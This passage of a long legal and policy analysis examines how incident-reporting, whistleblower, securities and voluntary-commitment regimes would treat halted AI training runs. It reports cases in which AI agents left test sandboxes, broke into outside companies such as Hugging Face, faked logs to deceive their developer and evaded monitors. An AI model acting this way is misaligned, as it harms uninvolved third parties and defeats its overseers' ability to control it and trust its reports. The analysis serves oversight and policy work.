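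KQED thinks the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower. It covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. KQED itself points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not instructed them to leave the test environment or break into another company. A broader reading is possible, since OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards and invited the models to exploit weaknesses. But the exclusion makes more sense as a way to spare developers a report each time a planned test catches a model lying than as an exemption for cases where a model has left the test and attacked a real company.

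The last element, a "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to establish. SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase. Hundreds of agents pursued an unauthorized attack on a third party, and Snow described this and the similar incidents as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved companies. That is evidence that a larger attack has become more likely. But OpenAI's witness stressed that the test lacked the safeguards of a released product and that three unusual conditions had combined to cause the escape. A lawyer might add that the agents wanted test answers and that Hugging Face stopped them by itself.

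Judging from the statute's wording, OpenAI had a reportable deception incident on this evidence if the increase in risk was material, but reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether it was. None of the critics Mission Local quotes argues that SB 53 required a report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told the newspaper that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, not SB 53. That is consistent with the officials' view but doesn't prove it, since prosecutors often choose the claims that are easiest to win.

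The dates also weaken the officials' conclusion. Snow spoke on 10 August, before METR published its findings about the agents in late August. OES may have already known about the faked logs, but it didn't mention them in its public explanation, and in its later statement to Mission Local it gave only the general purpose of the law.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. Its witness told the hearing that an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake and that Claude had not escaped a sandbox. The models had been told they had no internet access. As far as her account shows, they deceived nobody at Anthropic, so the deception rule wouldn't apply despite the intrusions. In California, whether a developer must report an attack that injures nobody and costs less than $1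 billion depends on whether the model deceived its developer, not on the effect on the victim.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's original definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a safety incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The examples included a model acting without a user's request, a theft or escape, and a loss of human control, according to San Francisco Public Press. A spokesman for the bill's author said the definition could include events that had not yet led to harm.

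The 2026 amendment replaced this with a list very close to California's. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article, gives the same four categories, including the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control result in death or injury. The attack would therefore raise the same question about deception in New York, although the law was not yet in force in July.

New York kept a much shorter deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

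The reasonable-belief rule matters because investigations can take weeks. At the August hearing, OpenAI's witness said he couldn't give a legal classification of the attack until the company finished its investigation. In California, a company might argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it knows how to classify the event. New York's wording makes that argument harder, because the facts a company knows can start the reporting period, even if it hasn't classified the event.

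Illinois will also require reports of critical safety incidents from 2027, and its similar definitions may lead to the same arguments about deception.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

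Signatories of the Code of Practice accept more precise deadlines. After learning of their model's involvement in an incident, they have two days to send a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

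The Code says that serious cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights to an outside system. This description fits the Hugging Face attack much better than anything in California's list. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had difficulty explaining why a break-in at another company fell outside this category. Its best argument would be that the Code can't enlarge the Act's definition, so a breach counts only if it also causes one of the four harms. Hugging Face's repair costs might be serious harm to property, and the theft of personal data might infringe fundamental rights, but OpenAI's witness said the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

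OpenAI could also claim the exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, than for the unreleased model. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include the AI Office.

The deadlines are easier to compare if one assumes that the attack was reportable everywhere and that all the deadlines ran from 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement.

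| Rule | Time for the first report | Deadline in this example |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 24 July |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 26 July |
| California | 15 days | 5 August |

OpenAI's voluntary announcement came before all of these. An earlier report might have been more valuable. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and Snow told the hearing that the company had seen similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI had learned enough by 26 June to believe its agents were deceiving it in a dangerous way, New York's deadline would have been 29 June, ten days before the agents began hacking on the internet. California's would have been 11 July, during the hacking.

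Two federal bills would also require faster reports than California does. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require reports within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four kinds of critical safety incident do not have to involve harm. A separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. Its list of reportable incidents includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

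### Why a pause can go unreported

Incident reports cover events that have happened, so a company that stops a training run because it fears what the model might do later has no incident to report in California, New York or the EU. The main exception is a halt that follows deception by the model, and even then the company reports the deception rather than the halt.

California's incident form has no question about whether the company paused after the incident. A company could describe the incident accurately without mentioning that it had stopped training, and OES would learn of the pause only if the company included it in the description or answered a follow-up question. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, but SB 53's incident rule would not have required it to disclose that.

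The EU Code is better in this respect. A signatory must report the chain of events that led to an incident and what it has done or intends to do in response. A company that halted a run because of the incident would have to mention the halt to answer honestly. It would also have to analyze the root cause, which may well be the reason it stopped. This explanation would go to the AI Office but probably not to the public.

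*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, says one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training (Fortune, 2026). Until the law changes, the state depends heavily on people inside the companies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) makes the same criticism of the whole law, arguing that without systematic verification, enforcement relies on media reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions.

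### Who can speak up in California

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. They cover employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, so an outside tester hired to examine a model during training might know why the run stopped and still have no protection under this section.

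A covered employee may disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The list of recipients does not include journalists or OES, although the Attorney General can pass information on to other state agencies.

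The company may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a disclosure or use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates on any investigation to the employee who made the disclosure, and generally share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

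Other employees have a narrower protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 leaves in place, when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. An engineer with no responsibility for safety can therefore tell the Attorney General that the company has broken SB 53, but can't rely on this section to report a lawful practice that seems dangerous.

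Neither law protects an employee merely for disclosing that a run was halted, so protection depends largely on why the company stopped and what it did afterward. The following results are inferences from the two statutes and apply to an employee who goes to the Attorney General.

| What happened | Employee who assesses incident risks | Engineer with no safety role |
|---|---|---|
| The model evaded its monitors, and staff still use the last checkpoint without new safeguards | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial | Protected only if the company appears to have broken a law |
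| The model evaded its monitors, and the company isolated it | Doubtful, because the danger may have passed | Probably not protected |
| The model evaded its monitors, and the company publicly blamed a chip shortage | Protected, because the statement probably violated SB 53 | Protected, for the same reason |
| The company ran out of money for the run | Not protected | Not protected |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to know about pauses, because a company that responds well to a dangerous discovery also removes much of an employee's legal basis for revealing it. The employee could argue that the danger will return if training resumes, or that other laboratories need a warning. The first argument fits the statute if the company plans to resume without adequate safeguards. The second fits less easily, because the statute requires the danger to come from the company's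 own activities.

In any of these cases, section 1107.1 would not protect an employee who told a newspaper, and the employee might breach a confidentiality agreement. Employee reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests, and the annual summary due from 2027 will be anonymized and aggregated. An employee can therefore sometimes tell officials the reason for a halt without the public ever learning it.

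### The EU channel and the federal bill

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects not only employees but also former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and is due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for confidential and anonymous reports. A contractor who tests models could use the channel to report that a provider had continued a dangerous training run without assessing the risks.

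The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker can go to the press if officials have taken no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The worker can be protected even if it is unclear whether the AI Act applies during training, because it is enough to have had reasonable grounds to believe the information fell within the directive's scope. But the information must still concern an actual or potential breach, and stopping a training run isn't one. An American employee might also find European protection hard to enforce against an employer in San Francisco.

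US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors in the AI industry who report concerns to their managers, federal regulators or Congress. It covers reports of violations of federal law, certain security lapses, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill could therefore protect an employee who reported that stopping a training run was not enough, but an employee who agreed with the decision to stop and wanted to tell the government the reasons for it would have a much weaker claim to protection.

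## Duties to investors

A developer whose shares trade on an American exchange also has to inform its investors. Federal securities law applies regardless of the size of the company's models or whether it has released them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules, and investors can also sue. The rules concern an event's effect on share value. Investors may therefore learn of a pause that no AI law requires the company to report, but little about the danger that prompted it.

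### When a halted run matters to investors

Most disclosure duties to investors cover only "material" facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. The company, Basic, had denied being in merger talks when it was in them. Because the talks might have failed, the Court told judges to weigh both how likely an event is and how much it would matter to the company.

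When a training run halts, managers may not know on the first day whether it will resume in an hour or never. Suppose they see a 10% chance that they will cancel the model, which would cost the company $20 billion in sales. The halt could well be material even though the run will probably resume. A two-hour stop to replace failed chips would not be material.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Its sales were running at an annual rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Six weeks of sales at that rate come to $9.3 billion, but the company keeps selling its existing models during the delay. If the next model would have raised sales by a fifth, getting it six weeks late would cost about $1.9 billion, or 2.3% of a year's revenue. SEC staff guidance from 1999 mentions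 5% as a common rule of thumb for when errors in accounts matter, but warns that smaller errors can matter too.

The effect on competition may be larger than the immediate loss. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A shareholder's lawyer would quote that. The company's lawyer could answer that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei made this point in his notes, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

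Investors may also care about the reason for a halt. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate question about "model misbehavior" was how it would affect Anthropic's ability to grow. Investors might doubt every later model if a training run stopped because the model kept evading its monitors, but not if it stopped for lack of electricity.

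### Why a company can still say nothing

A company doesn't have to publish a fact just because it is material. The Court in *Basic* wrote that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose. The main antifraud provision, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids both false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact.

The Court confirmed the limits of this rule in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to cut demand for it. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie should have discussed this risk in its regular reports. The Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the company to disclose the information. The omission must have made a statement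 misleading.

A listed developer that halts a training run and says nothing is fairly safe from a fraud suit by investors. If it tells investors that "work on our next model is progressing well" while the run is stopped, the halt could make that statement misleading. The investors would still have to show that the developer meant to deceive them or was reckless.

The law is stricter when a company sells shares to the public. Before the sale, the company files a registration statement with the SEC. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that statement left out a material fact that the rules required, and they don't have to prove intent. The SEC can also act against a listed company that omits required information from its regular reports, whether or not investors can sue.

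Insider trading law adds some pressure to disclose a pause. Until a material pause is public, executives who know about it must not trade the company's shares, and the company can't safely sell new ones. The company can comply by putting off these trades and sales, but a long delay becomes inconvenient.

### Where a pause might appear in the filings

Listed companies report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Stopping a training run isn't one of the events named on the form, so whether a halt leads to a report depends on what else happened.

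| What happened | Form 8-K item that might apply |
|---|---|
| Someone stole the model's weights, and the company stopped training | Item 1.05, material cybersecurity incidents |
| The company ended a major contract for computing power | Item 1.02, termination of a material agreement |
| The company wrote down the value of a data center | Item 2.06, material impairments |
| The chief executive resigned over the decision | Item 5.02, departures of directors and senior officers |
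| A test showed a dangerous capability, and the company stopped training | None, though it can report voluntarily under Item 7.01 or 8.01 |

Item 1.05, which the SEC added in 2023, requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, and it might cover some incidents caused by an AI model. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so a model that broke out of its test environment and altered its developer's logs could meet it. This is an inference from the definition, and a company could reply that an experiment on its own computers was authorized. Even if the item applied, it wouldn't require the company to disclose that it had stopped training.

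A company's annual reports (Form 10-K) and interim reports (Form 10-Q) must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. A long pause could qualify if the company expected to lose sales. The company could describe the effect as "a later release than planned" without giving a safety reason, if this didn't mislead investors.

The same reports contain risk factors, which warn investors of what might go wrong. A company can be liable for misleading investors if it warns that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed the private data of Google+ users, and Alphabet, its parent company, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.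 A developer that warns "we may pause training for safety reasons" when it has already paused a major run would risk a similar claim.

Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, prevents companies from telling favored investors first. If a senior official deliberately gives material information to a fund manager or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, the company must publish the information promptly, normally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading starts. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to government agencies or to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. A developer can therefore tell the AI Office about a halted run without having to announce it publicly.

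Confidentiality agreements matter a good deal for Anthropic because its suppliers are also shareholders. They owned nearly 30% of the company at the end of its first trading day, according to *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026). A supplier of computing power may have to know that a large run will start late. Under a confidentiality agreement, it could learn this before other shareholders but could not lawfully trade on it.

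### What Anthropic told investors, and when

A public version of Anthropic's registration statement became available to investors on 26 October 2026. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share and said that the SEC had declared the statement effective. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

Anthropic's prospectus, the part of its registration statement meant for buyers, presents safety largely as a possible cost to shareholders. The company warns that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and its stated public purpose,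 the responsible development of AI. Buyers thus had notice that the company might pause for reasons that don't serve their financial interests.

The document also gives an actual example. According to a Reuters story in NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Despite the headline, the company described postponing the run before it started.

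This may or may not be the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Both accounts concern the pretraining of a new model and give the security of its weights as a reason, and "more than a month" could mean at least six weeks. But Amodei also cited improving the model's alignment, which press accounts of the October filing do not mention, and he said the start had moved from November to January. The filing's past tense doesn't settle this, since a company can say in October that it has delayed a run planned for November.

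If Amodei's essay described the same delay as the registration statement, Anthropic had decided on it by 26 October, at least 24 days before the listing, and had already told investors the main facts. The essay then added the January date and a fuller explanation. If the essay described a separate delay, published accounts of it don't establish whether Anthropic decided on that delay before or after the listing. If Anthropic decided before 18 November, the registration rules may have required it to mention the delay. After the listing, it would have had no general duty to announce the delay. These accounts don't show that Anthropic broke a disclosure rule.

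Press coverage of the announcement, including PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), doesn't mention whether Anthropic filed a Form 8-K. No item on the form clearly required a filing, and a voluntary one would probably have repeated what was in the essay.

Anthropic's regular reports would have come too late to give investors their first notice of the postponement. EconoTimes reported that the final prospectus included revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so the next regular report should be the annual one. Under the usual timetable for a newly listed company, that is due by 31 March 2027, more than two months after the postponed run is supposed to start in January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary, which makes the January date less of a promise. This helps Anthropic because courts disagree about when a company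 must update an outdated forecast.

The share price is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the shares were up 8% at $99 during the day, and the gain for the whole day was reportedly nearly 16%. Investors may have approved of the caution, been relieved that Amodei reported no security incident, or reacted to his proposals for regulation or to unrelated news. Economists usually separate such causes by comparing a share's movement with its past behavior relative to the market, but this was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading. The rise also doesn't show that the delay was immaterial, because good news can be material too.

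The October filing told the public more about safety than just that there was a delay. It described four cases in which models reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one case, a model used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organization's system. Reuters called these failures previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had reported three similar break-ins in July, so part of what was new may have been the details. California's incident rule probably had not required any of this disclosure. Liability in a share offering gives a company good reason to include such facts, but that incentive weakens after the sale.

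These disclosures don't amount to a safety argument. An investor can judge the risk to revenue without knowing which safeguards were inadequate, how the company found out or what must improve before training begins. The filing's risk section is 93 pages long, according to CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Even so, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi). He understood the company to be telling investors that it would not slow frontier AI development by itself.

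Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public purpose. The company could explain any pauses in that report, but the statute doesn't mention them.

### A laboratory inside Alphabet, and a private company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. The $1.9 billion loss in the earlier example would be less than 0.5% of that. Alphabet could reasonably decide that a halted run was immaterial, even though the model would be just as dangerous as at a smaller company. The same halt at Anthropic would need a much closer look. Alphabet's accounts wouldn't reveal the halt either, because they combine the cost of developing general AI models with other shared expenses. A halt could still be material to Alphabet if it cast doubt on the models behind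 its main products, or if the cause exposed the group to large lawsuits.

OpenAI has no listed shares. The L.A. Times reported that it filed confidentially in June for a public offering, but on 19 November Mascarenhas and Lipschultz wrote in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI wasn't planning to go public before 2027. Based on that plan, it is still a private company as of 4 December 2026, so it files no 8-Ks or annual reports with the SEC, and Regulation FD doesn't apply to it.

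Rule 10b-5 also applies to private sales of shares. If OpenAI told investors in a funding round that training was on schedule while a major run was stopped, the investors could sue over the statement. Large investors can also negotiate a right to information, usually on condition that they keep it confidential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company delayed its public offering to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The delay also postponed when OpenAI would have to publish a registration statement and decide what to say in it about its own pauses.

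## Voluntary commitments made to governments

Developers have also made voluntary safety promises directly to governments. No agency can fine a company simply for breaking one of these promises, but they can apply to decisions that the laws don't cover. In 2024, a group of companies agreed not to develop a model at all if they couldn't make it safe enough.

### The first promises, in 2023

The Biden administration obtained the first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, none of which covers pausing development or withholding a model. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test their models for dangerous behavior before major releases, but a company could release a model whatever the tests found.

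The sixth commitment was to publish a report on every significant new public release of a model more powerful than GPT-4 and the others available at the time. The report was to include the safety tests, though a company could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. California's transparency report resembles this commitment, and neither covers models that are cancelled before release.

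The second commitment applies whether or not a model is released. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. If a company halted work on a model because it had learned to evade its monitors, that would be an obvious thing to share. But the firmest part of the promise was to set up or join a forum for sharing this information, and the forum didn't have to publish anything.

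Eight more companies joined in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that SB 53 and the EU AI Act have now ended its promise to publish reports. It would be harder to argue that they have ended its promise to warn other companies about dangerous capabilities, because neither law requires such warnings.

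At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided access for this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

### The Seoul promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published the commitments on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more companies had joined by the document's last update in February 2025. The signatories include Zhipu AI of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea.

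Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing or releasing it only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve this, the company would not develop or release the model at all.

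The Seoul text includes a stopping rule that applies during training. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, and the text encourages companies to consult their home governments about them only "as appropriate". The EU Code of Practice adopted a similar rule a year later, with the same weakness.

The signatories also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out these commitments. On a natural reading, a company that stops a run because a model has crossed a threshold should say something about it, since it is carrying out its commitment to stop. The company could answer that it has already published its general procedure and doesn't need to report each use of it.

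The Seoul commitments also let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Suppose a company stops training because its model has found a way to disable the software that runs power grids. The company could withhold the method, since publishing it would clearly increase risk. Announcing the halt probably would not, but the company could call its training schedule commercially sensitive, and it decides for itself whether the benefit to society justifies disclosure. Under the commitments, it should still share the details with trusted parties, including its home government, where appropriate. The commitments therefore come closer than SB 53 to requiring a company to give a government its reasons for a halt, but nobody can enforce them.

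The G7 countries published a code of conduct in October 2023 through their Hiroshima process. Under the code, organizations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that pose unacceptable risks, and they should report publicly on significant new releases. The code does not specify how to decide whether a risk is unacceptable or whom to tell. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added a questionnaire on how organizations follow the code, and it publishes the answers. Twenty organizations had replied in time for its first analysis that September. The questions concern general practices, so a developer could answer them all honestly without mentioning a training run it had stopped.

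In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to be more open about how they manage safety, but the commitments have no equivalent of the Seoul rule against developing a model.

### The June 2026 order and the 30-day review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump, who had revoked Biden's compulsory reporting scheme, signed an order that relies on voluntary cooperation. He was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

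*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a framework through which developers could work with the government before releasing a model. Participating companies give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that some in the industry had expected a longer review.

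The review concentrates on hacking. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency administers the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Because the tests are classified, the public is unlikely to see a model's score or learn how close it came to worrying officials. The tests might not reveal that a model is dangerous in some other way, for instance because it hides its mistakes from its developer.

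This arrangement could reveal some cancelled releases that SB 53 misses. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 15 October, gives the government access on 15 September and cancels the release on 28 September. Officials will have had the model for 13 days, and they will notice the cancellation when the release date passes. They can ask why, though the company can decline to answer. If the company had instead halted training in July, it would have had no finished model to submit, and the review would never have started.

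According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order states that it does not create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. News reports and legal summaries often say the order rules out compulsory licensing, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could replace the order.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord concerns AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

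The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording. The accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
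3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer explicitly covers training, which the corresponding part of SB 53 does not. If a model began disabling its monitors halfway through a run, a company following the accord should notice and report it to its board committee, which might decide to stop the run. But the accord does not mention stopping a run, and the reports go only to the board. Although the president signed the accord, it does not require companies to publish the reports or send them to the government. A company could follow all four layers and halt its most important run on the auditor's advice without telling anyone outside the company.

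The accord is also vague about what counts as an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and prescribes no single method. One company could hire a laboratory to attack its monitoring system for three months, while another could pay an accounting firm to confirm that it has a monitoring policy, and both could claim to have complied.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticized the pact's drafting. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the official says a CFIUS lawyer would strike out those words because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The official finds the word "will" only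 in the promise to meet regularly and set standards. This slightly understates the commitment, because the companies also say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, though they set no deadline for starting.

By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the case of a halted training run, the accord is weakest on verifiability. Outsiders can't tell whether a board committee received a report about a dangerous model, so they can't tell whether it ignored one.

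### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord's outside auditor resembles an idea that Dario Amodei proposed 17 days earlier, in an essay of 12 September. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both were public pledges rather than agreements with a government, but OpenAI now presents its program as part of what it agreed to under the accord.

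OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale in the summer with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of that pilot. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of Anthropic's first arrangements. Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's later arrangements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on thezvi.

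| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each, escorted on site, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
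| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |

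The terms for what reviewers can publish improved considerably between July and November. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary. METR can now tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and that METR disagrees, so an unreasonable redaction would embarrass the company. Reuters had reported shortly before that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

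An evaluator with this much access might well learn of a halted run. Apollo's access at OpenAI includes "training intervention records", which sound like where staff would note that they had stopped a run and why. But if Apollo learned of the halt only in conversation with an employee, it couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

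METR is probably in the best position to report a halt at Anthropic, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic might still ask METR to redact the date of a halt or the capability that prompted it, and METR's staff couldn't trade Anthropic's shares until a major halt was public. None of these agreements, as described, obliges an evaluator to report every halt. Apollo's two reports are about whether models could secretly work against their developers, so a run that OpenAI stopped because of what the model knew about viruses would be outside their subject.

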